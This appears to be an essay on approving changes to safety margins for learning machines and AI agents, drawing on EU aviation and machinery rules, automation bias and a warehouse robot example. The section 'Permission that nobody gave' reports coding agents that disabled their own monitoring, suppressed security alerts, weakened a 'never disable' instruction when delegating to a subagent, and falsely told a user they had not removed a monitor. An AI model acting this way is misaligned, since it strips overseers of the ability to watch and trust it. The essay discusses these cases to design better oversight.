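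European aviation law handles AI through its own approval system. The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, without interfering with the existing authorities and assessments. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out the new wording, which appears in seven articles of the civil aviation regulation. None of them mentions systems that learn in service. The AI Act's rule on changes fixed in advance doesn't apply directly to aircraft, so a manufacturer that wanted an aircraft to adjust its own limits in flight would have to agree on the permitted range with the aviation authority.

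| Rules | Changes that need no new approval | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Those that could not lead to a hazardous situation | From January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Those the provider fixed and documented at the first assessment | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA change plans | Those covered by a plan the FDA has accepted | Now |

### Approvals that check nothing

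Approval protects people only if the approver examines the request. Automation bias and approval fatigue can both weaken that examination. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, and it can affect even a single, unhurried decision. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that builds up as someone answers the same kind of request many times.

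Suppose a coding agent asks its user to approve 100 actions a day, and one in 500 is harmful, or about one every five days. Reading each request properly takes 30 seconds, or 50 minutes a day in total. A user who approves everything unread saves those 50 minutes and is still right 99.8% of the time. Neither the user nor an employer could tell from this accuracy rate that nobody was checking the requests.

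Many coding agents let the user approve a whole class of actions for the rest of a session, or turn off approval requests entirely. A user who does this after a hundred harmless requests has loosened the agent's safety margin because nothing went wrong, much as the warehouse robot stopped asking after 198 uneventful trials. The setting acts as a pre-approved range, but it often has no floor or expiry date.

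Automatic approval can still be sensible. If an agent works on a copy of the files and has no internet access, most of its actions can't hurt anyone. Asking about each one would only train the user to click without reading. It is better to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting the originals or sending money.

Automation bias needs a different remedy, which is for reviewers to write down their own figure for a safe distance before they see the machine's. Suppose that 5% of the changes a robot proposes are unsafe. A reviewer who works out the distance independently might catch 80% of them, leaving 1% of all proposals both unsafe and approved. A reviewer who starts from a form marked "recommended" might catch only 20%, which leaves 4%. A second independent reviewer would reduce the 1% to 0.2%, but one who trusts the first signature would catch almost none of the rest.

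An employer can test approvers by planting unsafe requests among the real ones, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. If an approver catches all 20 planted requests, the 95% upper bound on the approver's miss rate is 14%. The planted requests must look like real ones, and the system must not carry them out even if approved.

Under the Machinery Regulation, designers must try to avoid monitoring that requires long periods of concentration, and the information operators need to control a machine must not overload them. A robot that asked a picker to approve each of 200 approaches a day would be hard to reconcile with either rule.

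### Permission that nobody gave

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents, while doing ordinary engineering work inside the company, had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both considered whether to preserve the safeguard, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One treated an instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to suppress alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor so that a program would match an example it was copying, then falsely told the user it had not.

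Both agents inferred permission to change the monitoring from instructions about something else. Neither relied on a record free of incidents, so better accident statistics would not have prevented either case. Requiring explicit sign-off that names the monitor before any change to the monitoring would address the cause, provided that something other than the agent enforces the rule.

One requirement became weaker as it passed from agent to agent. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the second agent was told never to disable the monitor. When it gave part of the job to a subagent, it asked for monitoring only "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents then took this as permission to drop the monitoring. NASA's warnings about its booster joints had also become weaker as they moved up the organisation.

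The first case also shows how an agent can make its own record look uneventful. The monitor kept recording findings, but no person received an alert, so someone judging the agent by its alerts would have seen an uneventful period. Anyone who uses such a period as evidence should first check that the monitoring and the alerts were working throughout.

OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Two cases are too few to show how common the problem is, although the company had also seen several agents start new deployments with monitoring turned off. OpenAI requires an automatic reviewer for internal coding work, and has since instructed it to block attempts to disable monitoring. This reviewer needs testing with planted requests as much as a person does, because although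 it doesn't get tired of reading requests, it was already supposed to stop agents from getting round security measures.

### A sign-off for 1.5 metres

Suppose the warehouse asks to reduce the robot's distance from 2.0 m to 1.5 m. Under the Machinery Regulation, the request must go to the manufacturer unless the original risk assessment already covers the change. A useful sign-off would contain six things.

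| Item | Entry for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Change from the fixed baseline | From 2.0 m to 1.5 m, a cut of 25% |
| Evidence about the new margin | Brake tests, and recorded encounters recalculated for 1.5 m |
| Floor | 1.5 m, or the calculated distance if that is longer |
| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if the brakes, tyres, floor or software change |
| Automatic return | To 2.0 m after any contact or any clearance below 0.3 m |
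| Approver | A named safety engineer at the manufacturer |

The first entry always refers to the original distance, so a series of small cuts can't hide the total reduction. The approver should also see the 1.90 m that the standard calculation requires, because it immediately shows that the proposal needs new evidence about the robot or a lower speed.

Brake tests with the heaviest load would be more useful evidence than a thousand incident-free shifts at 2.0 m, which would not be enough. Suppose the tests give an average deceleration of 3.2 m/s², but the engineers can vouch only for 2.8. At the full speed of 1.0 m/s, the required distance is then 1.60 m, so the requested 1.5 m is 10 cm too short. With a speed limit of 0.9 m/s, the required distance falls to 1.49 m, and the request becomes acceptable on dry floors, where the engineers ran the tests. The walking speed in the calculation stays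 at 1.6 m/s.

The log of close encounters provides a second check. The earlier extreme-value estimate, with ξ at zero, assumed the old speed and brakes. It gave one accident in about 700 shifts at 1.5 m, or roughly one every eight months at three shifts a day, which would be reason enough to refuse if the speed and brakes were unchanged. The slower robot with stronger brakes stops in about 0.52 s instead of 0.70 s, so somebody walking towards it covers 0.83 m before it stops instead of 1.12 m. The engineers can recalculate each recorded encounter with the shorter stop, count how many would have ended in contact, and then send a dummy towards the robot to confirm the result.

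The robot's learning program must have no access to the floor. Approval should lapse unless somebody renews it, and the robot should then go back to 2.0 m and its original settings. Renewal should require evidence from the previous six months, or it could become as routine as NASA's waivers.

After a near miss, the robot should return to 2.0 m at once, without waiting for a meeting. The conformal controller would have restored only a fraction of the distance. A full return is inconvenient if the near miss was a fluke, but it lasts only until the approver has investigated. If clearances below 0.3 m happen once in 200 shifts, the robot will go back to 2.0 m about every ten weeks. At once in 20 shifts, it will do so about once a week, and the manager will have good evidence that 1.5 m is too short. The robot's sensors should record near misses, because staff who lose output after each one have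 a reason not to report them.

Naming one approver makes it clear who is responsible, which NASA's consensus reviews did not do. The approver needs the authority to refuse, time to examine the evidence and no responsibility for delivery targets. Choosing a picker or a shift supervisor would be unfair and ineffective. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility for new risks must stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology, not with workers. The pickers' representatives should still have a say, but agreeing to a risk shouldn't make them liable for a faulty brake test.

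### The cost of asking every time

An obvious objection to human sign-off is that it is too slow. Suppose a company runs 500 robots, and each needs one adjustment a week as loads, floors and brakes change. If every adjustment takes two hours to review, the reviews take 52,000 hours a year, the work of about 30 people. Most of the adjustments will be small, and many will make the robots safer.

Tightening a safety margin needs no approval. A robot that detects that its brakes are weakening should increase its distance immediately. Only loosening has to wait for approval, and a pre-approved range can cover most of those changes.

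The approver can sign off a rule instead of a number. The rule might let the robot choose any distance of at least 1.5 m that the standard calculation supports, using the lowest braking figure from the latest approved test. If one adjustment in 50 falls outside the range, the company reviews 520 a year instead of 26,000. Those reviews take 1,040 hours, less than one person's working year, not counting the time spent assessing the range itself.

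The approved range has to cover the combination of values, which the calculation does automatically. Setting a separate range for each value would be a mistake. An approver might accept distances down to 1.5 m and speeds up to 1.0 m/s, each of which is safe in some combination, but a robot that used both limits at once, with braking of 2.8 m/s², would be 10 cm too close. The range must also be defined relative to the original baseline, not the current distance.

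Pre-approved ranges don't suit some changes. A manufacturer can't pre-approve a response to a hazard it hasn't thought of, and the low use of the FDA's plans suggests that even foreseeable changes are hard to specify. A person should always decide on rule changes, such as raising the target risk or using an average walking speed.

Language-model agents can have pre-approved ranges when their actions have a natural measure, such as an amount of money. A customer-service agent might be allowed to grant refunds of up to £50 each, and £1,000 a day in total, without asking. Without the daily limit, the agent could give away any amount in £50 refunds. A high customer rating should not change either limit.

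A refusal boundary has no such measure, so the developer would have to approve a test instead. For example, a new version could go into service without further sign-off if it refused at least as many of a fixed set of harmful requests as the original. An agent with memory would have to retake the test as its memory grew, and lose access to the new entries if it failed.
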